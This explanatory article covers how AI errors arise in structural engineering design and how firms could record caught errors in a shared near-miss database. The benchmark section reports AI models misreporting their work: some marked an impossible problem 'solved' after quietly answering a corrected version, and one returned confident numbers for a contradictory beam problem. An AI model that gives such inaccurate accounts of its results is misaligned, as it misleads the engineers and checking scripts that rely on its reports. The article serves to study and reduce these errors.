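# Recording AI near-misses in engineering design: how to build and share an incident database

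## Where AI errors enter engineering design and who catches them

Structural and civil engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to look up design codes, draft calculations, write small programs, build computer models and read drawings. Much of this runs on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which generate text or computer code by predicting what is likely to come next. Some of the output is wrong. An incident database is a searchable collection of reports that others can learn from, about things that went wrong or nearly did. Aviation has kept such databases for decades. A database of AI near-misses in engineering would collect reports of errors that AI tools introduce into design work and someone catches in time.

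A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a check, a correction or luck (safety specialists disagree about exactly what the term covers). A caught AI error is a wrong or anomalous AI output in design work that someone noticed before anyone built from it. An escape is an error that passes every check and reaches construction or use. These categories overlap. If a reviewer strikes out an AI-generated formula that would have left a beam too weak, that is both a caught AI error and a near-miss. A misspelt street name noticed in a report is only a caught error. If a foreman spots an undersized beam after the crew has bolted it up but before the floor carries any load, that is both an escape and a near-miss.

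The construction industry's existing vocabulary does not quite fit AI near-misses. The Get It Right Initiative, a British non-profit that works to reduce mistakes in building, defines an error as any action or inaction that leads to rework, extra work or a defect (*Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction*, 2025). That definition is based on cost, so a dangerous number that an engineer deletes after ten minutes would hardly count.

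### One design, from brief to site

Once the client for a four-storey, steel-framed office has said what the building is for, the engineer settles the loads: the building's own weight, people and furniture, snow, wind and, in some places, earthquakes. The values come from design codes, and *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, guidance from the London-based Institution of Structural Engineers, lists finding the right code first among the uses of AI. Some firms connect a language model to their own library so that staff can question it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Others use machine learning to judge how rough the ground is around a site, which affects the wind load. *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession* (Sundal, Martin and colleagues, 2025) includes both uses among the pilot projects it collects from American firms. The errors to expect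 are a value from the wrong country or a superseded edition, or open ground classed as built-up, which lowers the design wind pressure. The Institution notes that a tool that designs to the first generation of Eurocodes, the European structural codes, may need to be retired when the second generation takes effect. A load error is hard to find later because the frame can be too weak even when every subsequent calculation is correct.

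The next step is the analysis model, a computer representation of the frame used to calculate the force in each part. Engineers use AI to help build these models and to write scripts that transfer data between programs. Sundal and colleagues give the example of a script that reads old manufacturing drawings of steel roof joists and turns them into input for analysis software, so that an engineer can check whether the roof can carry extra load. A misread digit goes straight into the model, as does a mix-up between kips and kilonewtons, which differ by a factor of about 4.4. The model may also treat the base of a column as rigidly fixed when the real one can rotate, and so underestimate how much the building will sway.

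The engineer sizes the beams, columns and connections using the code's formulas. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, observes that discussions of automation tend to focus on load calculations, connection checks and code compliance because these tasks are already so structured. Suppose the engineer asks a chatbot for the bending resistance of a beam and gets the formula for a beam whose top edge is held in place by the floor. If nothing holds that edge in the actual design, the beam can twist sideways well before it reaches the strength the formula gives. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, a companion guide on language models, advises engineers to ask for one formula at a time, with section, clause and equation numbers, and to do the calculation themselves.

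The next stage of design produces drawings, specifications and reports. AI tools draft reports and compare the building model with the specification and general notes. A drafting tool can put the wrong bolt size in a document, and a review tool can miss a wrong bolt size already on a drawing. The review tool's failure leaves no visible trace on the drawing.

The first person who can catch an AI error is the one who typed the question. In Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 52% of engineers said they still do rough hand calculations to check that the AI has not made something up. R&D World reports that the survey sampled 403 American engineers and engineering students, and that 88.8% of the AI users among them trust results only with verification. Respondents were reporting their own habits, and some were students, so the true figures in design offices may well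 be lower.

The next step is the design check, in which someone other than the author reviews the work. The Institution of Structural Engineers tells checkers to treat a language model's work as if a graduate had produced it, so they need to know the method well enough to see whether the author followed it. British highway practice grades checks from Category 0 to Category 3, with the checker more independent of the designer in the higher categories. In Categories 0 and 1, the designer may use a language model to tidy grammar or look for omissions, but the Institution strongly discourages using one as the checker. A competent chartered or licensed engineer has to check the work and accept responsibility for it.

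For Categories 2 and 3, the Institution says the designer must record which language model contributed to the work, and the checker must avoid that model and every product built on it. Many in-house tools are thin layers over the same few commercial models, so two tools with different names can miss the same errors. The advice is sound, but firms will find it hard to follow. The National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) in the United States found in research for a 2026 report that firms commonly rely on the AI inside software they already own. An engineer who uses an AI feature in a drafting package may not know which model it runs on.

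The building authority sees the design next. Some American municipalities have begun to use AI tools such as CivCheck and Archistar for a preliminary check of plans, according to Sundal and colleagues. Official reviewers generally test a submission against the rules and seldom redo the engineering, so it is unwise to rely on them to catch a wrong load or support condition. On site, apps now draft the engineer's visit report from photographs and spoken notes, and a draft can omit an important crack. Fabricators and site staff also catch design errors, for example when a fabricator queries a beam size before cutting the steel. An error that is still undetected when the beam is in the frame has escaped.

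### How many engineers use it

Published figures for AI adoption range from about a quarter to almost nine in ten, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The most useful survey here is from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors. Its *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) analysed 1,883 responses from construction professionals in the first quarter of 2026. It found that 39% of organisations were running early pilots, 19% used AI regularly in specific processes (up from 12% a year earlier) and about 4% used it widely. Nearly two-thirds of respondents called their organisation unprepared or only minimally prepared. However, the respondents were surveyors and construction professionals in general, few of whom design structures.

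In NCSEA's *A transformative era*, an undated summary with no sample size, almost 30% of the structural engineers surveyed reported using AI weekly or daily, and about 26% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. Surveys of broader groups give higher figures. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* reports 36% daily use in a survey the consultancy commissioned of architects, engineers, planners and digital officers. CIBSE Journal's *New survey reveals AI now integral to over a third* gives the sample as 5,000 people in ten countries. Arup's definition of AI includes large simulations and evolutionary algorithms, which engineers used long before chatbots. In the Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026), 88% of some 300 professionals use AI at work, but only 21% do so daily.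 At the low end, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported a survey by the software firm Bluebeam in which 27% of 1,000 respondents used AI in their operations and 52% still used paper during design.

AI use appears to be growing, but its current level is less clear. More than half of the American engineering firms in a survey of 628 executives are paying for dedicated AI staff (Jain, 2026, *Engineering Firms Report Rebounding Economic Confidence, Accelerating AI Investment*). Among British architects, whose drawings structural engineers work from, the share of practices using AI on most projects rose from 59% to 74% in a year (CIC, 2026, *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture*).

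All of these surveys count people or firms, but a database would need a denominator that measures the amount of AI-assisted work that produced the reported errors. Without it, fifty reports about one tool could mean that the tool is error-prone or that many people use it.

### Why a language model's error is not an ordinary bug

Engineers have long dealt with faulty software. If a column-design program contains a wrong coefficient, the same input gives the same wrong answer on every computer that runs that version. One user can report the error, another can reproduce it, and the vendor can warn all users and issue a numbered fix.

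Errors made by language models can be hard to reproduce. The models normally choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can produce the right formula once and a wrong one later. The vendor can also replace the model without changing the product's name, so a prompt that a firm tested in March may behave differently in June even though the firm changed nothing. An engineer's report of an error may therefore be correct even if a colleague can't reproduce it.

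An important exception is a script that a language model writes and an engineer saves. Any mistake in it becomes an ordinary bug that recurs under the same conditions and is copied into every project that reuses the file.

The appearance of AI output matters as much as its variability. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study by the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, the ACEC Research Institute, notes that generative AI produces material that often appears authoritative regardless of its accuracy. A nervous graduate hedges or asks for help, but the Institution of Structural Engineers warns that language models are overconfident and unlikely to ask. It also warns that they often produce equations that do not exist in the code, an error usually called hallucination. An engineer who checks the code, as the Institution recommends, can catch an invented clause fairly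 easily, but is less likely to notice when a real, correctly quoted clause does not apply to the beam in question.

The Institution also warns about arithmetic, but that part of its guide quotes a GPT-4 answer curated in June 2025, and models have improved since. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told ASCE that even if models are one day right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% will only be harder to find. He was speaking from experience and offered no measurement, but it is plausible that a checker who has seen forty-nine good answers in a row would read the fiftieth less carefully.

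### Who answers for the work

American licensing rules require the engineer who seals a set of drawings to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing it closely enough to answer for it, even if AI did the drafting. The ACEC Research Institute interviewed 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials, and every group held that engineers remain responsible for what they deliver. The Institute acknowledges that 21 interviews cannot measure opinion across the profession, but agreement between insurers and software vendors about who is to blame is still informative. In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers similarly holds the person who used the language model responsible for the quality of the result.

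The rule determines who is responsible for an error, but not whether that person can spot it. One respondent to the survey by Storey and colleagues worried that newly qualified staff were already using AI and "blindly trusting it". Prevatt argues that engineers acquire judgment by working through calculations and then watching how real structures behave, so if software takes over the routine work, fewer of them will have that judgment when they become the checkers. The Institution of Structural Engineers suggests that firms keep these tools from their most junior engineers until those engineers have shown that they understand the process themselves.

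### What happens to a caught error

Whoever finds an AI error in a design normally corrects it and carries on. Building sites are better than design offices at recording errors. According to GIRI, the contractor EKFB and the software company Buildprompt are feeding past non-conformance reports from HS2, the British high-speed railway, into an AI system that looks for recurring causes. These reports are forms that record work falling short of requirements. When an engineer deletes a wrong formula from a draft calculation, nobody fills in such a form. If a checker finds the formula instead, they may leave a red mark in the margin, but the mark shows what changed and rarely shows that a chatbot proposed the original formula.

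A graduate usually remembers a senior engineer's correction, but a correction typed into a chatbot generally helps only in that conversation, and the engineer at the next desk may get the same wrong formula tomorrow. The Institution of Structural Engineers asks every organisation that uses AI to set up a way to report concerns, possibly anonymously, shut down an unsafe tool, and trace other projects where the same error may have gone unnoticed. This would provide most of an incident database, but only for one firm, and another practice using the same tool on the same kind of beam would not hear about the error. Schemes such as CROSS collect structural safety concerns from across the profession, but they receive a caught AI error only if a busy engineer who has already fixed it decides it is worth writing down.

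## Deciding whether caught errors are worth recording

An engineer who has fixed an AI error gains almost nothing by writing it up. Any benefit goes to other people, so whether the error is worth recording depends on what they can learn from a mistake that did no damage.

The argument for recording caught errors is that they often begin in the same way as errors that escape checking, with the same tool, a similar question and the same missing information. Caught errors are also far more common than escapes, and an office can study one the same afternoon, while the prompt is still on the screen and before anything is built. An escape may take decades to be discovered, sometimes because it has hurt people. Safety researchers have long argued about whether small events and serious ones share causes, so that part of the case needs the most testing.

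### How many lessons for each escape

As an invented example, suppose a group of firms produces 10,000 AI-assisted calculations in a year, 2% of them are wrong, and checkers catch 95% of the wrong ones. The checkers would catch 190 of the 200 wrong calculations and miss 10, so the firms would have 19 caught errors to learn from for each one they miss.

More generally, if firms produce N calculations with an error rate p, and checks catch a share c of the errors, there are N × p × c caught errors and N × p × (1 − c) escapes. Dividing caught errors by escapes cancels N and p and leaves c/(1 − c). The ratio therefore depends only on how good the checks are. For the same 200 wrong calculations:

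| Catch rate | Caught errors | Escapes | Caught errors per escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 9 |
| 95% | 190 | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 198 | 2 | 99 |

In practice the imbalance is larger, because firms find out about few of their escapes. Structural codes require safety margins, so a beam 10% weaker than it should be will probably carry its load for the life of the building. A firm could know about all 190 caught errors and none of the 10 escapes.

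A NASA paper, *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, describes a problem with launch records that count only successes and failures. A programme with several near-misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single freak failure. Similarly, two engineering firms with no known escapes look equally good, even if one corrects a dangerous error every week.

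Most safety incidents reported in hospitals are also harmless. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near-misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Such figures depend on what staff choose to report, so they are only a rough guide to how often things go wrong.

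The figure of 19 is too optimistic, however, because checkers catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. Suppose that 160 of the 200 errors are obvious, such as invented clauses and results ten times too large, and that 40 are subtle, such as a real clause applied to the wrong kind of beam. Checkers catch 159 of the obvious errors and 31 of the subtle ones. The totals are still 190 caught and 10 escaped, but subtle errors make up only 16% of the caught errors and 90% of the escapes. Anyone who studied the caught errors in proportion to their number would spend most of the time on obvious errors, which almost never escape.

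The case for recording caught errors still holds, though the number supporting it is much smaller. The 31 subtle ones amount to about three and a half for each subtle escape, and unlike the escapes, they come with an explanation of what the checker noticed.

### The same fault in many offices

Many engineering tools run on the same few AI models, so one model can give the same wrong answer to engineers in hundreds of offices. When a graduate misreads a table, the mistake usually stays in one office.

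Take a steel connection in which the bolts pass through a thick packing plate, a spacer that fills a gap between two parts. The Eurocode for steel joints reduces the strength of the bolts if the packing is thicker than a third of the bolt's diameter. Suppose that a popular model tends to leave out this reduction. Thirty firms each meet the error once in a year, and each firm corrects it and puts it down to a bad day for the chatbot. No firm has seen enough to recognise a pattern, although anyone who saw all thirty cases together would recognise it at once. (How much firms gain by pooling reports is a separate calculation.)

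Switching to another vendor's model may help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The tests did not involve structural design, and models have changed since, but the finding makes it more likely that engineers using rival products run into some of the same faults.

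A shared fault won't look the same at every firm, because firms phrase their questions differently, connect their models to different documents, and get answers that vary by chance. Thirty firms might therefore see thirty errors that look slightly different, which is another reason a single firm would struggle to spot the pattern.

### What an unrecognised modelling error can cost

The loss of the Sleipner A platform shows how expensive a wrong number in an analysis can be. The gas platform was meant to stand in the Norwegian North Sea on a concrete base of tall hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger as a test when a cell wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the bottom. Nobody died, but the usual estimate of the economic loss is about $700 million.

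Investigators traced the failure largely to the computer analysis, which used the finite element method to divide the structure into small pieces and calculate the forces in each one. Where three cells met, the pieces were too crudely shaped to give accurate results, and the analysis understated the shear, the force that tends to slice through a wall, by about 47%. The walls were too thin for the actual shear, and their reinforcement was poorly anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, and the base had failed at about 65.

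The software ran normally, the results looked plausible, and the engineers who sized the walls used a number that was already wrong. No language model was involved, but an AI-built analysis model could fail in much the same way. A near-miss database would have helped only if someone had already caught and reported a similar mistake.

Most escapes cost far less than Sleipner. GIRI estimates that avoidable errors of all kinds, nearly all of them unrelated to AI, cost the British construction industry £10–25 billion a year. Recording is cheap by comparison. If each of the 190 caught errors takes ten minutes to write up, 10,000 calculations require about 32 hours of writing, or roughly £3,200 at an assumed £100 an hour. Preventing one moderately awkward repair on site could pay for the year's writing. Somebody also has to read the records and act on them, which costs more and is easier to neglect.

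### Whether small errors warn of large ones

The idea that minor events warn of major ones goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this 1:29:300 ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing enough small accidents would also make serious ones rarer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of 300 near-misses for each harmful event, which may well come from Heinrich's ratio.

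The numbers have a weak foundation because the records behind them are not available to check, as Fred Manuele, an American safety consultant and one of Heinrich's best-known critics, pointed out. A more serious criticism is that minor and fatal accidents can have different causes. People sprain ankles on untidy floors and die when cranes topple, so a site can halve its injury count by tidying its floors and still leave the crane as dangerous as before. A design office could make the same mistake by counting misspelt street names alongside wrong support conditions. A better spellchecker would then reduce the number of "AI errors" without making any building safer.

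Later evidence is mixed. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be higher in years when non-fatal accidents were lower, the opposite of what the triangle predicts. Changes in how faithfully firms reported minor injuries might partly explain this. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) sorted the causes of British railway incidents into 21 types and compared their proportions across near-misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed people. The proportions differed significantly for only three types. They called this qualified support for the idea of common causes.

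These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Finnish figures combine every kind of building-site accident, whereas the railway study examined the causes of individual incidents within one industry. Near-misses are a better guide to disasters of the same kind than to disasters in general. This is fairly encouraging for design errors. If a chatbot gives the wrong formula for a beam, whether anyone catches it may depend on how tired the checker is, but the cause of the error is the same either way. Caught errors can't fully explain why checks fail. That requires studying errors that passed a check and were discovered later.

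Catherine Tinsley, a management researcher at Georgetown University, goes further and writes that near-misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That may be true, but the claim rests on looking back from disasters. Investigators who search a disaster's history for warnings will usually find some, while few people search the history of a project that went well. Judging how much weight a near-miss deserves also requires knowing how many similar near-misses were not followed by a disaster.

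### How near-misses can make people less careful

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, distinguishes rare narrow escapes that leave people shaken from small, everyday failures that cause no immediate harm and that people tend to misread or ignore. Most caught AI errors are the everyday kind.

In one study from *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one, even though luck had helped avert failure.

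Another experiment put participants in charge of a simulated Mars rover, which could damage its wheels. All participants saw data on how often the wheels failed, and the near-miss group read one extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that near-miss information led people to choose the riskier option because the danger felt smaller to them. The researchers distinguish this felt risk from the statistical risk calculated from the data.

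Feeling safer after a near-miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, for an average of 25%. After three trials without a failure, the lower figure becomes more likely, and by Bayes' rule the average should fall to about 17%. But if the person already knows the risk is 40%, those three trials should not change the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation for their results and concluded that people were still discounting important information.

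The effect also appears outside space missions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that hearing about earlier near-misses can make people underestimate a storm. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both professional risk experts and the public behaved less protectively after a near-miss. Training may therefore not protect chartered engineers from the effect.

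This research is difficult to apply to design checks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term near-miss to good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes last-minute efforts that avert a crisis. A checker who finds an error by working methodically through a calculation has not been lucky. The catch is evidence that the check works, so some confidence afterwards is justified. The experiments apply much better to an engineer who notices a wrong load only because a similar job happens to be lying on the next desk.

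The later research also offers a remedy. *Close encounters* reports that people take fewer precautions when they see a lucky outcome as a disaster that the system avoided, and more when they see the same outcome as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon thinks that the difference comes from how bad people imagine the consequences to be, and that their estimate of the likelihood hardly changes.

This makes the wording of a database entry unexpectedly important. "Checker corrected beam formula, no impact on project" encourages the reader to relax. "Beam would have had half the strength it needed; checker noticed only because the span looked odd" describes the same event and should have the opposite effect. A monthly notice announcing 190 errors caught and none missed is probably the worst thing a firm could circulate. The experiments involved hurricanes, cruises and oil rigs, so we don't know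 how large any such effect would be in a design office.

Managers have some influence too. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study by Peter Madsen and colleagues of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. People recognised more near-misses for what they were when leaders stressed the project's significance, and when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. A firm that praises AI only for saving time should expect its staff to report few problems with it.

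### Whether recording near-misses prevents accidents

The evidence that near-miss programmes reduce accidents is thinner than their popularity suggests. Wei and Heim claim that reducing near-misses can also reduce harm, citing a study of near-miss reporting in the process industries (Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, 1999). But a company that starts taking near-misses seriously usually improves its training, supervision and equipment at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement in safety came from the reports.

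The most informative study is probably *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. Using records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, they found that an airline's safety improved after accidents, including accidents at other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. Safety did not improve after near-misses that lacked clear signs of danger.

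That result supports recording caught errors. Companies can learn from events that hurt nobody, and even from other companies' misfortunes, but they learn little from a harmless-looking event unless someone explains why it was dangerous. Collecting many reports is not enough by itself. Thousands of close approaches between helicopters and airliners had been recorded before the midair collision over Washington in January 2025. None of this evidence comes from design offices, where errors take longer to cause harm and researchers would need many years to measure an effect.

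### If the checks already work

A count of caught errors doesn't show what share of errors the checks catch. A firm that caught 190 might have missed 10 or 50. A sceptical partner who wants to spend the firm's money on checking rather than on recording therefore can't use the count to prove that the checks work.

A record of who found which errors makes it possible to estimate how many were missed. Suppose that two engineers, Anna and Ben, independently check the same batch of calculations. Anna finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. Ben found 24 of Anna's 40, or 60%. If he finds 60% of errors in general, his 30 are 60% of a total of about 50. Between them they found 46, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some errors tend to fool both checkers, which is likely with fluent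 AI output, but even a low estimate is more useful than assuming that nothing got through.

A check can also catch an error without removing its cause. GIRI describes a hypothetical AI scheduling tool that proposes going ahead with a concrete pour because a mislabelled status update makes the preceding work look complete. Someone reads the tool's reasoning, sees that nobody has signed off the reinforcement inspection, and delays the pour. Unless somebody also corrects the labelling, the tool may make the same proposal for the next floor, and a reviewer in a hurry might miss the error.

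The partner has a point about priorities. A firm that can't find time to check its AI-assisted work properly should fix that before it builds a database.

### If the models keep improving

Models have improved quickly, so a record of this year's mistakes might be useless by the time anyone has analysed it. The ACEC Research Institute expects hallucinations and similar faults to diminish, but both it and Dan Reynolds of Walter P Moore think the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

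A model with a tenth of the error rate in the earlier example would produce 20 wrong calculations in 10,000 instead of 200. If checkers still catch 95% of them, only one escapes, and the sceptics are right that the problem has mostly gone away. If the remaining errors are so plausible that checkers catch only half, 10 escape, as many as before. Firms would then have only 10 caught errors to learn from, so each would be more useful. The Institute's argument is a forecast that isn't based on measured catch rates, and the true number of escapes could lie anywhere between these cases. Greater use of AI would raise that number whatever the catch rate.

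Better models also won't remove errors that begin with the information an engineer supplies. Several of the Institute's interviewees said that hallucinations frequently occur because the AI lacks engineering context, and that the underlying technology is not fundamentally unreliable. These interviewees were technology vendors and consultants, who have an obvious interest in blaming the customer's data. Still, even a very capable model can't design a second floor to support a heavy machine that was left out of the input.

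The objection holds for some records. A note that a particular model made arithmetic slips in 2024 is little help to someone using its successor, and people who rely on a database full of such notes will watch for dangers that no longer exist. Records of other errors, such as an engineer forgetting to say which edition of the code applied, will stay useful for much longer.

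## Deciding which AI errors to record

An office can't practically write up every mistake its AI tools make. Suppose that 50 engineers each ask a chatbot 20 questions a day and find an error in one answer in 20. That makes 50 errors a day, or about 11,000 in a working year of 220 days. At ten minutes each, the write-ups would take more than 1,800 hours, which is a full-time job. Errors in finished calculations, like the 190 in the earlier example, are much rarer. Most of the 11,000 are slips that an engineer fixes and forgets, so a firm needs a rule for deciding which errors matter enough to record.

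### Definitions of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, for instance to someone's health, to property or to critical infrastructure. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Under these definitions, a dangerous beam formula that a checker strikes out is a hazard, not an incident. The European Union's AI Act also requires actual harm for what it calls a serious incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

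The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press reports, uses a wider definition. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An issue is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A variant is a repeat of a known incident, with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system.

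The bolted connection with the thick packing plate shows how issues, incidents and variants differ. The chatbot's tendency to leave out the strength reduction is an issue. If one firm nearly orders a connection with too few bolts as a result, that is an incident, and if another firm later does the same with the same chatbot, that is a variant. Under a strict reading of the definition, the second firm's error would be a new incident if it used a rival chatbot. This is awkward because rival models often make the same mistakes.

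Wei and Heim define incidents as events that caused harm or could have caused harm. This is the best starting point for an engineering database. The OECD's definition of an incident would leave the database almost empty until a structure failed, and its definition of a hazard would admit nearly any weakness in a tool. But Wei and Heim don't claim their definition is ready for practical use, and "could have caused harm" is still broad. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near-miss as an open problem, along with whether to count a recurring failure once or many times. They also found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI that engineers could copy.

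### Whether a routine catch is a near-miss

Suppose a checker finds the dangerous beam formula during a routine check. One view is that this was not a near-miss, because engineers make mistakes and the check caught this one as intended. Tinsley and colleagues would probably agree, since they reserve the term for outcomes that depended on chance. Counting routine catches also makes careful firms look bad, because the firm that checks most thoroughly will report the most near-misses.

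The opposing view is that the checker may have been the only safeguard against ordering steel based on the formula, and another firm's checker might miss the error. Many hospitals take this view. When a pharmacist stops a tenfold overdose before it reaches the patient, the hospital calls it a "good catch", thanks the pharmacist and still treats the event as a near-miss. The name makes reporting less embarrassing, and someone still has to ask how the overdose got onto the prescription.

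The hospitals' answer suits a database better, because its readers want to know what the AI got wrong, regardless of who noticed. But some errors come much closer to being built than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the design check finds 90% of wrong beam sizes and the fabricator queries 20% of those that remain. A wrong size that the engineer spots in the chatbot's answer would otherwise have had an 8% chance of reaching the frame (0.1 × 0.8). If the checker finds it, the chance was 80%. If the fabricator finds it, no later check would have stopped it. A rule for recording should therefore consider how far an error got as well as how bad it was.

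### What AI gets wrong in engineering tests

Test results go out of date quickly. In 2025, *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* reported tests of Meta's Llama 3.3 on eight beam problems. The model showed a qualitative grasp of mechanics, but it could not reliably repeat a correct answer or handle changes to loads and supports. Current models do much better on textbook problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 13 models 52 standard mechanics problems, and 11 of the models solved at least 45.

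On 25 harder problems, the models' scores ranged from zero to 25. These problems combined two kinds of behaviour that textbooks usually treat separately, such as a beam's elastic bending and its later yielding. Models with mid-range scores mostly went wrong by taking a recognisable textbook shortcut, which in a design office could mean leaving out the effect that governs the design.

Yang and Wang also wrote 30 pairs of problems, each with a valid version and a physically impossible one. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by about 3.5 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge at that end reads 2.8 mm downward. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the end had stayed down and returned a full set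 of numbers.

Three more recent Claude models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model mentioned the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem, but still labelled the original "solved". (AI raters sorted the replies, with numerical checks on the answers.) An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the correction, but a script that reads only the label will pass on the numbers with no warning that they answer a different problem.

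The same model could also behave differently from one run to the next. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later one, although the prompts and the reported model name had not changed. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had altered the model or whether the model's answers simply vary that much. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, rejected all 30, but they tested it only once. Researchers allow for this variation by repeating their tests, as *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) did with ten runs for each problem, but a busy engineer usually asks only once.

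The most detailed results on code clauses come from Hong Kong. For *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on the city's fire code. The commercial models answered roughly 80–90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Naming the jurisdiction usually raised scores; without it, xAI's Grok-4 fell from 90% to about 84%.

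The models did worse on open questions, which are closer to what engineers ask. Practising architects and fire engineers gave the answers average accuracy scores of 57 to 66 out of 100. Flawed answers earned partial credit, so these averages are not the share of correct answers. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause got 80, one that left out critical information got 60, and one with fabricated content got 30. The experts scored every model higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing is weak evidence that an answer is right about the code.

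The models in that test included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their makers have long since replaced, so current models would probably score higher. Qiu and colleagues also had to drop 32 of the 100 open questions from the human scoring because the experts disagreed too much about the answers, and that finding will stay relevant longer than the scores. Some reports of a wrong clause will likewise turn out to be disputes about what the code means, so someone competent has to confirm the error before other firms rely on the report.

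AI models have quickly become better at reading engineering drawings. In *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered only 53% of questions about large engineering drawings. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a different set of questions, about bridge and tunnel drawings. On single sheets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 93%.

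The types of mistakes models make may change more slowly than their scores. In a sample of errors that Li and colleagues sorted by cause, only 12% came from misreading a local detail. Nearly half came from failing to work out how parts of the drawing relate; for example, a model can read "450" correctly but attach it to the wrong beam.

Revising a drawing is much harder for current models than reading one. Zheng and colleagues gave each model an existing sheet and a new dimension, and asked for the revised sheet. Across 19 such tasks, GPT-6 Astra got 48% of the changed values right. One task was to lengthen a reinforcing bar from 3,430 to 5,042 mm in the cap of an abutment, the support at the end of a bridge. The designer's new cap was wider and skewed, but Astra kept it rectangular. It also made another bar 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm and left a third bar unchanged, so every total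 in the schedule was wrong.

Across the tasks, Astra removed 82% of the values that needed to be removed, so most of its wrong sheets would look properly revised. The researchers compared the sheets with the designers' files but did not assess whether the structures would have been safe. None of these tests measured how often an AI error would be dangerous if someone built from it.

### Types of error

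These results and the weak points in the design process suggest a short list of error types:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong load or support condition | The analysis model has a fixed column base where the real base can rotate |
| Invented or outdated clause | A formula comes from a superseded edition of the code |
| Unit error | A load in kips goes into the model as kilonewtons |
| Omitted failure mode | The calculation covers bending but ignores sideways twisting |
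| Misread drawing | A correct dimension ends up on the wrong beam |
| Change not carried through | The slab gets wider but the number of bars stays the same |
| Unsafe recommendation stated confidently | A chatbot approves removing a wall without asking what it supports |
| Unexplained change between runs | The same prompt gives two different beam sizes in a week |

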